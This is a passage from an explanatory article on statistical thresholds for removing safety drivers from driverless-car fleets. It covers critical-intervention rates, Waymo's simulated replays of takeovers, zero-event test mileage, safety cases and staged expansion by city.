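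A share of one in five is plausible, even though a critical incident is by definition one in which a crash is likely, because a careful reviewer also logs doubtful cases as critical and other people act to save themselves. The man with the mattress, for example, might have jumped back between the vans. The share has to come from replaying the interventions in simulation, and small changes in it matter as much as changes in the target. The table below gives the fewest miles allowed between critical interventions, again with no crashes under supervision.

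| Target: one crash per | Share 0.05 | Share 0.2 | Share 0.5 | Share 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 miles (average driver) | 15,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 600,000 miles (twice as good) | 30,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 million miles | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 10 million miles | 500,000 | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |

The share of critical interventions that would have ended in a crash applies only to the log it was calculated from. Suppose a company has logged 100 critical interventions, of which 20 would have ended in a crash. It then removes 60 that were plainly harmless. The share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the expected number of crashes is still 20. If the company keeps using 0.2 with the remaining 40 interventions, it will predict only eight crashes. Honest relabelling doesn't change the prediction when the share and the count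 come from the same log, which is a good reason to require both together.

The assumption of no crashes under supervision is also too optimistic. Human benchmarks include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so the fleet's rate must include them too, and even a perfect car can be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were struck from behind in two-car crashes 0.43 times per million miles. If a supervised fleet had only those crashes, at the same rate, a target of one crash per million miles would allow 0.57 more per million, and the limit would tighten from one critical intervention per 200,000 miles to one per 351,000. If the supervised fleet already crashes more often than the target allows, it can't meet the target however rare critical interventions are.

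Mistakes by remote staff also count against the allowance. If their bad advice created one critical incident every two million miles, the rate used earlier as an illustration, and 20% of those incidents ended in a crash, it would add 0.1 crashes per million miles.

The formula also assumes that the safety driver took over whenever she needed to and never caused a crash by taking over needlessly. It assumes that the software, roads and weather stay the same after she leaves. If a company removes the driver and opens a new district in the same week, its old intervention rate is weak evidence about the new district.

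### Injuries and deaths

The reviewer has to repeat the calculation for each class of severity, because counting all crashes alike would treat a dented bumper and a broken leg as equal. In NHTSA's 2024 figures, about 27% of police-reported crashes injured someone and 0.6% killed someone. If one critical intervention in five would have ended in a crash, and those crashes were as severe as ordinary ones, about one intervention in 20 would have ended in an injury and one in 1,000 in a death. The table uses those shares first, then worse ones. The targets and the worse shares are illustrative.

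| Outcome | Target: one per | Share of interventions | Fewest miles between critical interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any police-reportable crash | 1 million miles | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Injury crash | 2 million miles | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Injury crash, many pedestrians involved | 2 million miles | 0.15 | 300,000 |
| Fatal crash | 60 million miles | 0.001 | 60,000 |
| Fatal crash, fast roads | 60 million miles | 0.01 | 600,000 |

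The fleet has to meet every limit that applies to it, so the strictest one becomes the threshold. With an ordinary mix of crashes, the limit for all crashes is the strictest. If the software handles pedestrians worst, the injury limit is the strictest, and on fast roads the limit for deaths may be. Estimates of the fatal share are close to guesswork, since a simulation that is good for distinguishing near misses from collisions may still be poor for distinguishing serious injuries from deaths. I would therefore trust the injury limit more, and treat the limit for deaths as a warning when it is the strictest.

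### What the same rate means for a large fleet

An incident rate that seems low in a test programme can be too high for a commercial service. If ten test cars each cover 1,000 miles a week and average one critical incident per 10,000 miles, the fleet will have about one incident a week. An engineer who rides in one of the cars every day might wait ten weeks to see one.

At one critical incident per 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have 400 critical incidents a week. If a fifth of them ended in crashes, the fleet would have 80 crashes a week. Average human drivers would be involved in about 13 police-reported crashes over the same distance. At the limit in the worked case, one critical incident per 200,000 miles, the fleet would have 20 critical incidents and four crashes a week.

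Templeton makes the same point about passengers who see a car complete 200 perfect drives and conclude that it is almost ready, when it may be only 1% of the way there.

The threshold is a rate per mile, so it does not depend on fleet size, but at the same rate a larger fleet has more crashes for the public to see. At four million miles a week, a fleet exactly as safe as the average American driver would be in a fatal crash about every 15 weeks, and every one of those crashes would involve the same company's software. This is an argument for requiring a service to be clearly safer than the average human driver before it grows large, even if the average is a defensible place to start.

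### Rival standards of "safe enough"

The least demanding standard in common use is that the car should do no more harm per mile than human drivers do. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Elon Musk has said he wants to be "twice as good" as human drivers, which can be a much stricter standard. In the example with rear-end crashes, the supervised fleet already had 0.43 crashes per million miles. Halving the target from 1 crash per million miles to 0.5 therefore cuts the remaining allowance from 0.57 to 0.07, and the limit on critical interventions from one per 351,000 miles to one per 2.9 million.

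The average driver is also an odd standard for a driverless car. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating those rates does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Scanlon and colleagues describe an alternative benchmark that adjusts crash rates to those of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious "model driver". NHTSA's alcohol figures give a rough idea of the difference. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024, and leaving them out lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober drivers is uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the miles were driven drunk.

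Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops automated driving systems, combines a statistical test with a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*). The system's mean time between failures should be at least as good as human statistics, and the company should be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

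The strictness of the first requirement depends on what counts as a failure. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, so the share in the formula is 1 and the failure rate can be no higher than the crash allowance. It argues that there is no such clear definition for errors in driving decisions. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest car would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and it would block the road. Society accepts some risk there so that traffic can move. Mobileye wants regulators to specify how much risk is acceptable and then set the acceptable time between failures, using the human figure as a starting point.

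Koopman agrees that both of Mobileye's conditions are necessary but says they are not enough, because a good average can hide conduct that nobody would tolerate. In his deliberately extreme example, all of a country's cars drive themselves and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. In a more plausible example, robotaxis never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. On 2024 figures, pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,080 to about 21,000, yet total road deaths could still fall from 39,254 to not much more than 21,000.

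At the rates in the worked case, a fleet could also have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but injure more pedestrians. Suppose it has one critical intervention per 200,000 miles. Without the driver, 15% of these incidents would injure a pedestrian, and none would cause any other injury. If no injuries came from other causes, the fleet would have 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, 80% below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. But Waymo's figures also imply that human drivers on the same roads injure a pedestrian about 0.34 times per million miles, so the fleet would injure pedestrians at more than twice the human rate. To match human drivers on pedestrian injuries alone, it could have no more than one critical intervention per 440,000 miles.

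Koopman's solution is a list of separate minimum conditions. Besides a positive risk balance, they include driving as defensively as a competent professional, adding no substantial risk for any identifiable group, obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to, and never behaving in a way that could get a human driver's licence revoked. Better performance on one condition can't make up for failing another. Once a car meets a condition, he sees no reason to delay for further improvement on it.

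Some of his conditions are hard to apply when deciding whether to remove the driver. He also wants robotaxis not to increase deaths by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer public transport, and no test fleet can show that in advance. The condition on risk to particular groups is much easier to apply, because the reviewer can run the formula again for pedestrians, cyclists and children wherever a benchmark exists. Reckless behaviour needs a separate rule, because a car that runs red lights has a fault to fix even if it hasn't yet caused a crash.

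Waymo does not judge safety by the average alone. It says that its published crash comparisons measure the effect of its service and are not meant to establish what is "safe enough". It makes that judgement before release, through a separate safety case.

### Why published targets differ so widely

Targets for driverless cars differ by factors of thousands or millions. Much of that difference comes from which events are counted, not from how cautious anyone is. Human drivers in San Francisco make contact with something about every 15,000 miles, and American drivers are in a fatal crash about every 59 million miles, so severity alone can account for a factor of nearly 4,000. Limits on interventions and limits on crashes also differ, by the share of interventions that would otherwise have ended in a crash. In the worked case, a limit of one intervention per 200,000 miles is the same standard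 as a limit of one crash per million miles.

The strictest commonly cited limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It comes from aviation, where regulators apply it to failures that could destroy an airliner. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, or about 500 times the distance an American vehicle covers per fatal crash. Applying this limit to the whole car would rule out driverless cars for the foreseeable future, because no fleet could drive far enough to show that it met the limit.

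The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators started from about one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours, and assumed that an airliner has around a hundred different failures that could cause one, so each was allowed a hundredth of the total. For a car averaging 30 mph, ten million hours is 300 million miles, about five times the distance humans drive per fatal crash. That is still demanding, but it is in the same range as other proposals. The billion-hour figure may suit a single part whose failure would be deadly, such as the brakes, but using it for all critical incidents together applies one part's limit to the whole car.

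Before comparing two targets, a reader has to know how severe the incidents in each one are, what unit it uses, whether it is for crashes or interventions, and whether it covers the whole car or only part of it.

### What the law requires

British law compares automated vehicles with a good driver instead of an average one. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first aim excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, as the "model driver" benchmark does, and the second is close to a positive risk balance for the whole country. The Act contains no crash rate or intervention rate, so someone still has to decide what rate meets the "careful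 and competent" standard.

The United States has no federal minimum for how well an automated system must drive. Its vehicle safety standards mostly concern equipment, and manufacturers certify their own cars. The rule changes that NHTSA announced in September 2025 would adapt standards on gear selectors, windscreen clearing and lights to vehicles built without manual controls, but none sets a limit on critical incidents.

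NHTSA can also force a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Koopman notes that recalls address a specific fault, such as driving into flood water, and do not cover a car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might never trigger a recall. NHTSA would also struggle to spot such a fleet from its own data, because its crash-reporting order does not require companies to report their mileage.

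## Measuring the critical rate and knowing when there is enough evidence

A company with a threshold of, say, one critical intervention per 200,000 miles has to measure its own rate while a safety driver is still in the car. The driver prevents the crashes the company wants to count, so the company has to work out what would have happened without the driver. After a long run with no critical intervention, it also has to decide whether the system is good or the run was luck.

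### Replaying a takeover

Engineers estimate what would have happened by replaying the takeover in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this for its service near Phoenix, Arizona. Applied to the man with the mattress, the method would work like this:

1. The engineers load the recorded scene up to the moment of the takeover, including the car's position, speed and acceleration and the data from its sensors.
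2. They run the driving software on the recording to see what path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. Here the simulated car continues at 50 km/h.
3. They compare that path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the two never overlap, they count no contact. Here they overlap, because the man was still in the road.
4. The man's recorded movements were a response to a car that braked, so an overlap does not prove there would have been a crash. The engineers replace those movements with a model of how a person responds to danger, which includes a reaction time and physical limits. The simulated man may or may not get back between the vans.
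5. If the model still predicts contact, they estimate the severity from what the car hits, the speed and the angle.

Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version that was in the car that day. A newer version would probably have done better, but Schwall and colleagues point out that its engineers had already learned from those takeovers. Testing it on them would tend to overstate how well it handles new situations.

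In the third step, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, the engineers use the human model only when the recorded paths overlap. The model can therefore remove false crashes from the count, but it can't add crashes that the first comparison missed. Suppose the safety driver brakes and sounds the horn, and a cyclist stops. In the replay, the car drives on, the cyclist still stops as recorded, and the takeover looks unnecessary. Without the horn, the cyclist might have ridden into the car's path.

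The model also gives only one response to each situation, although real people's responses vary. If 100 takeovers each had a 5% chance of ending in a crash, about five crashes would have followed, but a model in which everyone reacts in the typical way could predict none. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead, though this adds complexity.

### Waymo's Arizona study

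The study covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. The cars came into contact with something 20 times. Simulated replays added 27 contacts that the safety drivers had prevented. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the safety driver had taken over and softened the impact, so the study counted those two as simulated contacts, with the worse outcome from the simulation. The totals are therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

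| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In terms of the earlier formula, the fleet had about 3.3 contacts per million miles despite the safety drivers, and would have had another 4.4 without them. The total of 7.7 per million miles is about one contact every 130,000 miles. This total includes touches at walking pace, so it isn't comparable with police-reported crash rates.

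The table also shows that the actual contacts are misleading on their own. They suggest that the main problem was other drivers rear-ending Waymo's cars, which a safety driver can do little about. The collisions that safety drivers prevented were mostly at junctions and in lane changes, where people are more likely to get hurt. Of the 47 actual and simulated contacts, eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight happened only in simulation. In four other simulated collisions, the Waymo car was turning right when someone tried to pass it on the right.

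In all eight of the worst contacts, another road user broke a rule or made a mistake. In one, a lorry ran a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo car braked fully but only slowed from 44 mph to 31. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) would not count collisions that are caused by someone else's misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This is fair only if the human benchmark leaves them out too.

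More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. With 27 prevented contacts, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or more than one every 230 miles. Only a tiny fraction of these involved safety.

### How the safety driver affects the count

Safety drivers are supposed to take over early. An unnecessary takeover does little harm to the crash estimate, because simulating what would have happened without it usually shows no crash. But the earlier a driver takes over, the further ahead engineers have to simulate, and predictions of what people will do become less reliable with every second.

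A safety driver will also miss some dangers. If she does nothing, events unfold as they would have without her, so a crash she fails to prevent is still recorded as an actual crash. The crash estimate can therefore remain accurate despite her lapses, but the count of critical interventions will be too low. A driver who notices nothing logs no critical interventions, and if she also happens not to crash, her car will appear to meet the threshold.

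Koopman argues that this problem gets worse as the software improves. A driver who sees the system fail every few minutes stays alert. After weeks without a failure, her attention drifts, even though the system may still fail far too often to drive alone. Suppose early software has a dangerous failure every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes about once per 100,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better but the driver relaxes and catches only 90% of failures, the crash rate stays the same. These rates are invented, and Koopman's own curves are also hypothetical. He concludes that companies need to supervise their safety drivers more strictly as the software matures, even though they will be tempted to relax.

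Waymo selected drivers with good records, trained them, and monitored them continually for drowsiness. A reviewer should ask for evidence of such measures and have someone search all the recordings for close calls, including those in which nobody took over. If the search finds close calls that the driver should have acted on, the logged intervention rate understates how often intervention was needed.

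### What Tesla owners' logs can show

Some Tesla owners log the drives they take using the company's driver-assistance software and mark the takeovers they thought were critical, and volunteer websites pool these logs. Owners decide what counts as critical, and they can't replay a takeover to find out whether they were right. They also choose which drives to report. An owner may be more likely to log a drive after a fright, which makes the software look worse, or after an impressive trip, which makes it look better. The pooled totals also mix different roads, cars and software versions.

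Even so, such logs can show that a system is far from ready. Suppose owners reported 1,000 critical takeovers in 500,000 miles, or one every 500 miles. If nine out of ten were false alarms, the rate would still be one per 5,000 miles, which is 40 times the worked case's threshold of one per 200,000. The logs can't establish that a system is close to the threshold, because a few unreported events would then change the answer. They may also reveal a large change between two software versions if the same people drive the same roads and report in the same way. They don't measure the critical rate of a robotaxi service, which may use different software and keeps to a chosen area.

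### The zero-event rule

Suppose a fleet has driven a long way without a critical intervention. The reviewer wants to know what rates this rules out. If the true rate is *p* per mile and every mile is an independent trial, the chance of no event in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). For 95% confidence, she chooses *n* so that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

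**miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ target rate ≈ 3.00 ÷ target rate**

To show that events are rarer than one per million miles, the fleet must therefore drive three million miles without one.

The same rule shows how little a passenger learns from personal experience. Two hundred faultless ten-mile drives add up to 2,000 miles. Dividing by three gives 667, so those drives rule out only failure rates above about one per 667 miles. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles on average would complete all 200 drives without a failure about 14% of the time.

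If an event does occur, the fleet needs more miles. The chance of at most one event is e^(−*pn*) × (1 + *pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is 4.74. One event therefore raises the factor from 3.00 to 4.74, and each further event raises it again.

| Target rate | No events (3.00) | One event (4.74) | Two events (6.30) | Five events (10.51) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 200,000 miles | 600,000 miles | 950,000 | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
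| One per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 3.1 million | 5.3 million |
| One per million miles | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 10.5 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million | 964 million |

Waymo's Arizona study recorded no actual or simulated contact likely to cause severe injury. By the zero-event rule, 6.1 million miles without such a contact rule out only rates above one per two million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage was too small to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. The 65,000 driverless miles included one contact of any severity, so they rule out only contact rates above one per 13,700 miles.

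According to the first row of the table, a fleet could show that it meets the target of one crash per million miles with 600,000 clean miles instead of three million, provided that one critical intervention in five would have ended in a crash, as in the worked case. But a log with no critical interventions contains nothing to replay, so the one-in-five share has to come from an older log, and probably from older software. If the true share is one in two, the same 600,000 miles support only a claim of one crash per 400,000 miles.

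### Good fleets that fail and bad fleets that pass

A 95% confidence level limits how often a fleet at the maximum permitted rate passes by luck, but it doesn't ensure that a good fleet is likely to pass. A fleet with half the permitted rate would pass the zero-event test only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass about 74% of the time.

Crashes the car could not have avoided make this worse. A car that made no mistakes but was struck from behind as often as human drivers are, 0.43 times per million miles, would have a nearly three in four chance of at least one crash in three million miles. It would then fail a test that requires no crashes over that distance to show a rate below one per million miles. To have about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to plan a test of about 14 million miles that allows up to eight crashes.

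The company has to choose the mileage and the number of permitted events before it starts. Otherwise it can keep driving after a failure and test again. A fleet exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt. If the company may try again at 4.74 times the average distance between events at the limit, with one event allowed, the chance rises to nearly 8%. A third attempt at 6.30 times that distance takes it above 9%. Changing the dates has a similar effect, because a company could make its record look better by stopping the count just before a collision. Waymo made its record look worse by extending its count of driverless miles to the end of September 2020 specifically to include the only collision.

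The rule also assumes that miles are independent. A car that drives the same ten-mile loop 1,000 times covers 10,000 miles but only one set of junctions, and if it can handle them once, it will probably handle them again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how an assessor can draw conservative conclusions when she doubts that successive miles are independent. The reviewer should ask how much of the mileage came from repeated routes, and how often the cars drove at night, in rain and near schools.

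### Why deaths are out of reach before release

The last row of the table comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the think tank RAND. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

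That is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers if its true death rate was 20% lower. It would need about five billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

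The 275 million mile figure is based on deaths per mile. The earlier benchmark, under which a vehicle is involved in a fatal crash once every 59 million miles, would require about 177 million. At four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, which seemed far-fetched in 2016. But it drives most of those miles without a safety driver, so they can't have informed the original decision to remove the driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that nobody may be able to measure safety accurately until many driverless cars are on the road.

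The required test distance is more manageable for injuries. Using a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock put the required injury-free distance at 3.9 million miles. A well-funded test programme can drive that far, provided that the software stays the same.

### New software and new streets

The software rarely stays the same for long. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, needs 30 weeks to cover three million miles. If the company releases new software every six weeks, no version will reach that total. Strictly, the mileage count restarts with each release, because a change that fixes many faults may also introduce a new one.

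Some of the old evidence should still count after a software update, since most of the software may be unchanged. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo combines test data for the new release with road data from earlier releases that are still relevant to how the car behaves. They accept that different kinds of data give different degrees of confidence, but they don't publish a rule for how much the old miles count. It's hard to see how a simple one could work, because a new pedestrian detector would invalidate most of the evidence about pedestrians, while a change to the passengers' map display would invalidate almost none of the evidence.

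*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical work that uses safe operation before a software change to support claims about the software after it. One version assumes that the change was an improvement and calculates how much confidence carries over, but a cautious reviewer would want to test that assumption. Running the new release through every old takeover helps, but this evidence is limited because engineers have already studied those cases.

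Moving to new streets also weakens the evidence. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole, unlike the districts that its commercial service later favoured. The car therefore gained its early experience on easier streets than it later served, even within the same city. A move to another city can also bring different weather and road layouts. If a fleet has driven three million miles in Phoenix and 100,000 in a new city, all without a critical incident, the local miles rule out only rates above one per 33,000 miles. The reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the Phoenix miles, and should look for differences that matter, such as trams, snow or narrow streets with parked vans.

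### Starting from what engineers already know

The zero-event rule ignores what an assessor usually already knows about the car from component tests, design reviews or the record of earlier systems. Bayesian methods let her combine that knowledge with the evidence from road miles, but an optimistic starting belief could affect the result more than the miles do.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes a cautious method. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 80% confident the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses whichever detailed belief consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

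Suppose the target is one event per million miles, and an assessor has grounds to believe the true rate is at most a tenth of that. If she starts out 90% confident in this belief, about 830,000 clean miles bring her to 95% confidence that the fleet meets the target. At 80% she needs 1.7 million, and at 50% she needs 3.3 million. The last figure is more than the ordinary rule requires because the method assumes that all her remaining doubt lies just above the limit, where clean miles are least informative. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. For the fatality target, however, even an assessor who starts out 90% confident would need about 76 million clean miles.

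Another approach is to test parts of the system separately. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. Engineers could then check each part with tens of thousands of examples instead of hundreds of millions. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used small image collections to test whether neural networks make unrelated mistakes. Even their most varied networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6. At that correlation, the camera and lidar systems would both miss about one pedestrian in 17,000. Using different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to allow the full reduction in testing. These were simple classification tasks, so the figure may not apply to real cars, but a company that relies on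 errors being unrelated has to measure their correlation.

### Simulating whole scenarios

Replays begin with something that happened to a test car. Engineers can also build scenarios and run each one thousands of times with small changes in speed, timing and visibility. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how to turn the results into a risk estimate. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs on the road by the chance of a crash and by the severity of that crash, then add up the figures for all scenarios in the operating domain.

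For example, a pedestrian might step out from between parked vans once every 20,000 miles. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian in one run out of 100, this scenario contributes one crash per two million miles. Engineers can calculate this rate without waiting for a crash and repeat the calculation overnight for a new software release.

The main weakness is that a scenario nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total. If every simulated pedestrian has a clearly visible outline, the estimate omits crashes involving people like the man with the mattress and is therefore too low. A simulation can also overstate how well the car's sensors work. If the true chance of hitting the pedestrian is one in 50, that scenario's contribution doubles to one crash per million miles, which equals the whole allowance in the worked case. The reviewer should therefore ask how well the simulator predicted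 events that later happened on the road, and how often test drives still encounter situations missing from the library.

### Counting near misses

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so a fleet can measure their rate in fewer miles. Engineers might define a near miss as a moment when two road users would have collided within a second if neither had changed course. The precision formula that Kalra and Paddock use requires about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. If near misses occur once every 10,000 miles on average, a fleet would record 96 in about 960,000 miles.

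To predict crashes from near misses, the company has to know how many near misses occur for each crash. If it assumes 100, a near miss every 10,000 miles implies a crash every million miles. If the true number is 30, the fleet will crash every 300,000 miles, and counting near misses more precisely won't reveal the mistake. A ratio from human driving may not apply, because software and people fail in different ways. A distracted driver often looks up and brakes at the last moment, but software that has not recognised an object may never brake.

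Relying on the car's own sensors can also leave near misses uncounted. If the software doesn't register the man with the mattress, a program that searches its output for near misses won't find that one. Independent recordings or human review can reduce this problem.

Waymo now predicts its collision rate by combining real collisions, simulated ones and near collisions from testing and past service, according to Favarò and colleagues. The company breaks the result down by severity and compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. Schwall and colleagues suggest that analysts may also learn about severe collisions from the geometry of low-severity contacts. For example, a gentle contact at a crossing could have been a serious crash at higher speed, which is probably not true of one in a car park.

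### Safety cases and release criteria

None of these methods is enough alone, so a company has to combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver at an acceptable risk". More specific claims about pedestrians, junctions, brakes or remote staff support it, and each needs evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's version. The format makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask which claim covers pedestrians carrying large objects, for example, and what tests support it.

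Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) is the most detailed public description of how a company decides on a release. It lists twelve criteria, including the predicted collision rate and how the car responds to other people's mistakes, compared with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Others cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, rare crashes with high injury potential, improper stops and cybersecurity. Staff responsible for each method report their results, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The paper says that Waymo applies the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, and that the industry has no consensus on how to make release decisions.

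The criteria are stated without numbers. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum benchmarks. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single figure, so the final judgement is qualitative. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. Under the published rules, a board could let good results elsewhere outweigh a predicted collision rate that missed its target, although nothing in the published account suggests that Waymo has done this.

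The greater weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and people who want to launch a service can find reasons to believe it is ready. At Waymo, a separate team prepares the case and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Waymo also sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. To verify this, an outsider would need to see the dated targets next to the results, and Waymo's paper includes neither.

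## Taking the driver out in stages and checking the crash record

No test fleet drives far enough to measure how often its cars will kill someone, so a company can meet all its release criteria without knowing that rate. But it can control how far the cars drive before it finds out. Companies therefore take the safety driver out of a few cars on a few roads first, and add more cars and roads as the driverless record grows.

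A small fleet with a hidden software fault is just as dangerous per mile as a large one, but it hurts fewer people before somebody notices. Suppose the fault makes the software ten times as deadly as the average American driver, with a fatal crash every 5.9 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would have a fatal crash about every ten days. Ten cars driving 1,000 miles a week each would average more than 11 years between fatal crashes. If the fault also multiplied injury crashes by ten, those ten cars would have an injury crash about every 11 weeks, so the company would probably discover the fault from an injury long before anyone died.

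More testing beforehand can't replace this step. The newsletter Understanding Robots argues that people want evidence that a driverless service is safe before they allow a large one, but only a large one can produce that evidence. Even tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little, because public roads are much less predictable. The newsletter also warns that good results on chosen routes, or with a safety driver aboard, may not carry over to a full service.

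The size of each step also matters, because a fault that did not show up in earlier driving can do far more damage in a large step than in a small one. If a step doubles the fleet's total mileage, the company has one mile of experience for every mile it is about to drive. If a step multiplies the total by ten, the company is about to drive nine miles for every mile of experience.

### The stages and what should halt them

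The table shows one reasonable sequence. The crash limits assume the target from the worked case, one police-reportable crash per million miles.

| Stage | Riders and cars | Roads and hours | What should halt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | Staff or nobody aboard; about ten cars | A few familiar streets, low speeds, dry weather | Any crash the software should have avoided; any failed safe stop |
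| Invited public | Selected riders; tens of cars | One district, longer hours | Two police-reportable crashes in the first 200,000 miles; the same dangerous fault twice |
| Open service | Anyone; hundreds of cars | A whole city, at night and in rain | Four such crashes in the first million miles; remote staff answering too late |
| Expansion | Anyone; thousands of cars | More cities, faster roads | Sixteen such crashes in the first ten million miles; one city clearly worse than the rest |

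A fleet that only just meets the target has an 18% chance of at least one crash in its first 200,000 miles, so one crash is weak evidence that a fleet misses the target. The chance of two or more in that distance is less than 2%. The chance is also about 2% for four or more in a million miles, and about 5% for 16 or more in ten million. Checking the count at every stage makes a false alarm more likely, but a needless pause wastes only time and money.

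When the cause of a dangerous event is plain, the company should act without waiting for crash statistics. If a driverless car runs a red light because it misread the signal, the company should stop driving wherever that could happen again, even if its crash rate is on target. A car that handles heavy rain badly can stay in the depot when it rains and run at other times. But if engineers can't explain a serious crash, the company has to put a driver back in every car, because it doesn't know which roads or hours are safe.

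Going back a stage is harder for some vehicles than for others. A human can take over the driver's seat of a converted Model Y again, but the production version of Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so the operator would have to take a Cybercab fleet off the road.

### How Waymo expanded

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Waymo started small in each city, according to the mileage that Teoh and colleagues took from the company's publications. The last column comes from Waymo's safety page.

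| City | Service began | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Total to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

Mileage grew faster in later cities. Los Angeles went from 140,000 miles to five million in a single year, a 36-fold increase that is hard to justify unless experience in Phoenix and San Francisco is some evidence of safety in Los Angeles. Waymo also widened access gradually. It opened the San Francisco service to everyone and ended the Los Angeles waiting list only in 2024, according to Waymo's timeline. Its driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024. In October 2026 the company was again starting with a few cities, planning to carry riders in a new version of its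 Ojai vehicle in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas before adding others (Waymo, 2026).

The early crash record was encouraging but weak evidence. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers in cities would average about four over that distance, but a fleet only as safe as they are would still have two or fewer about 23% of the time.

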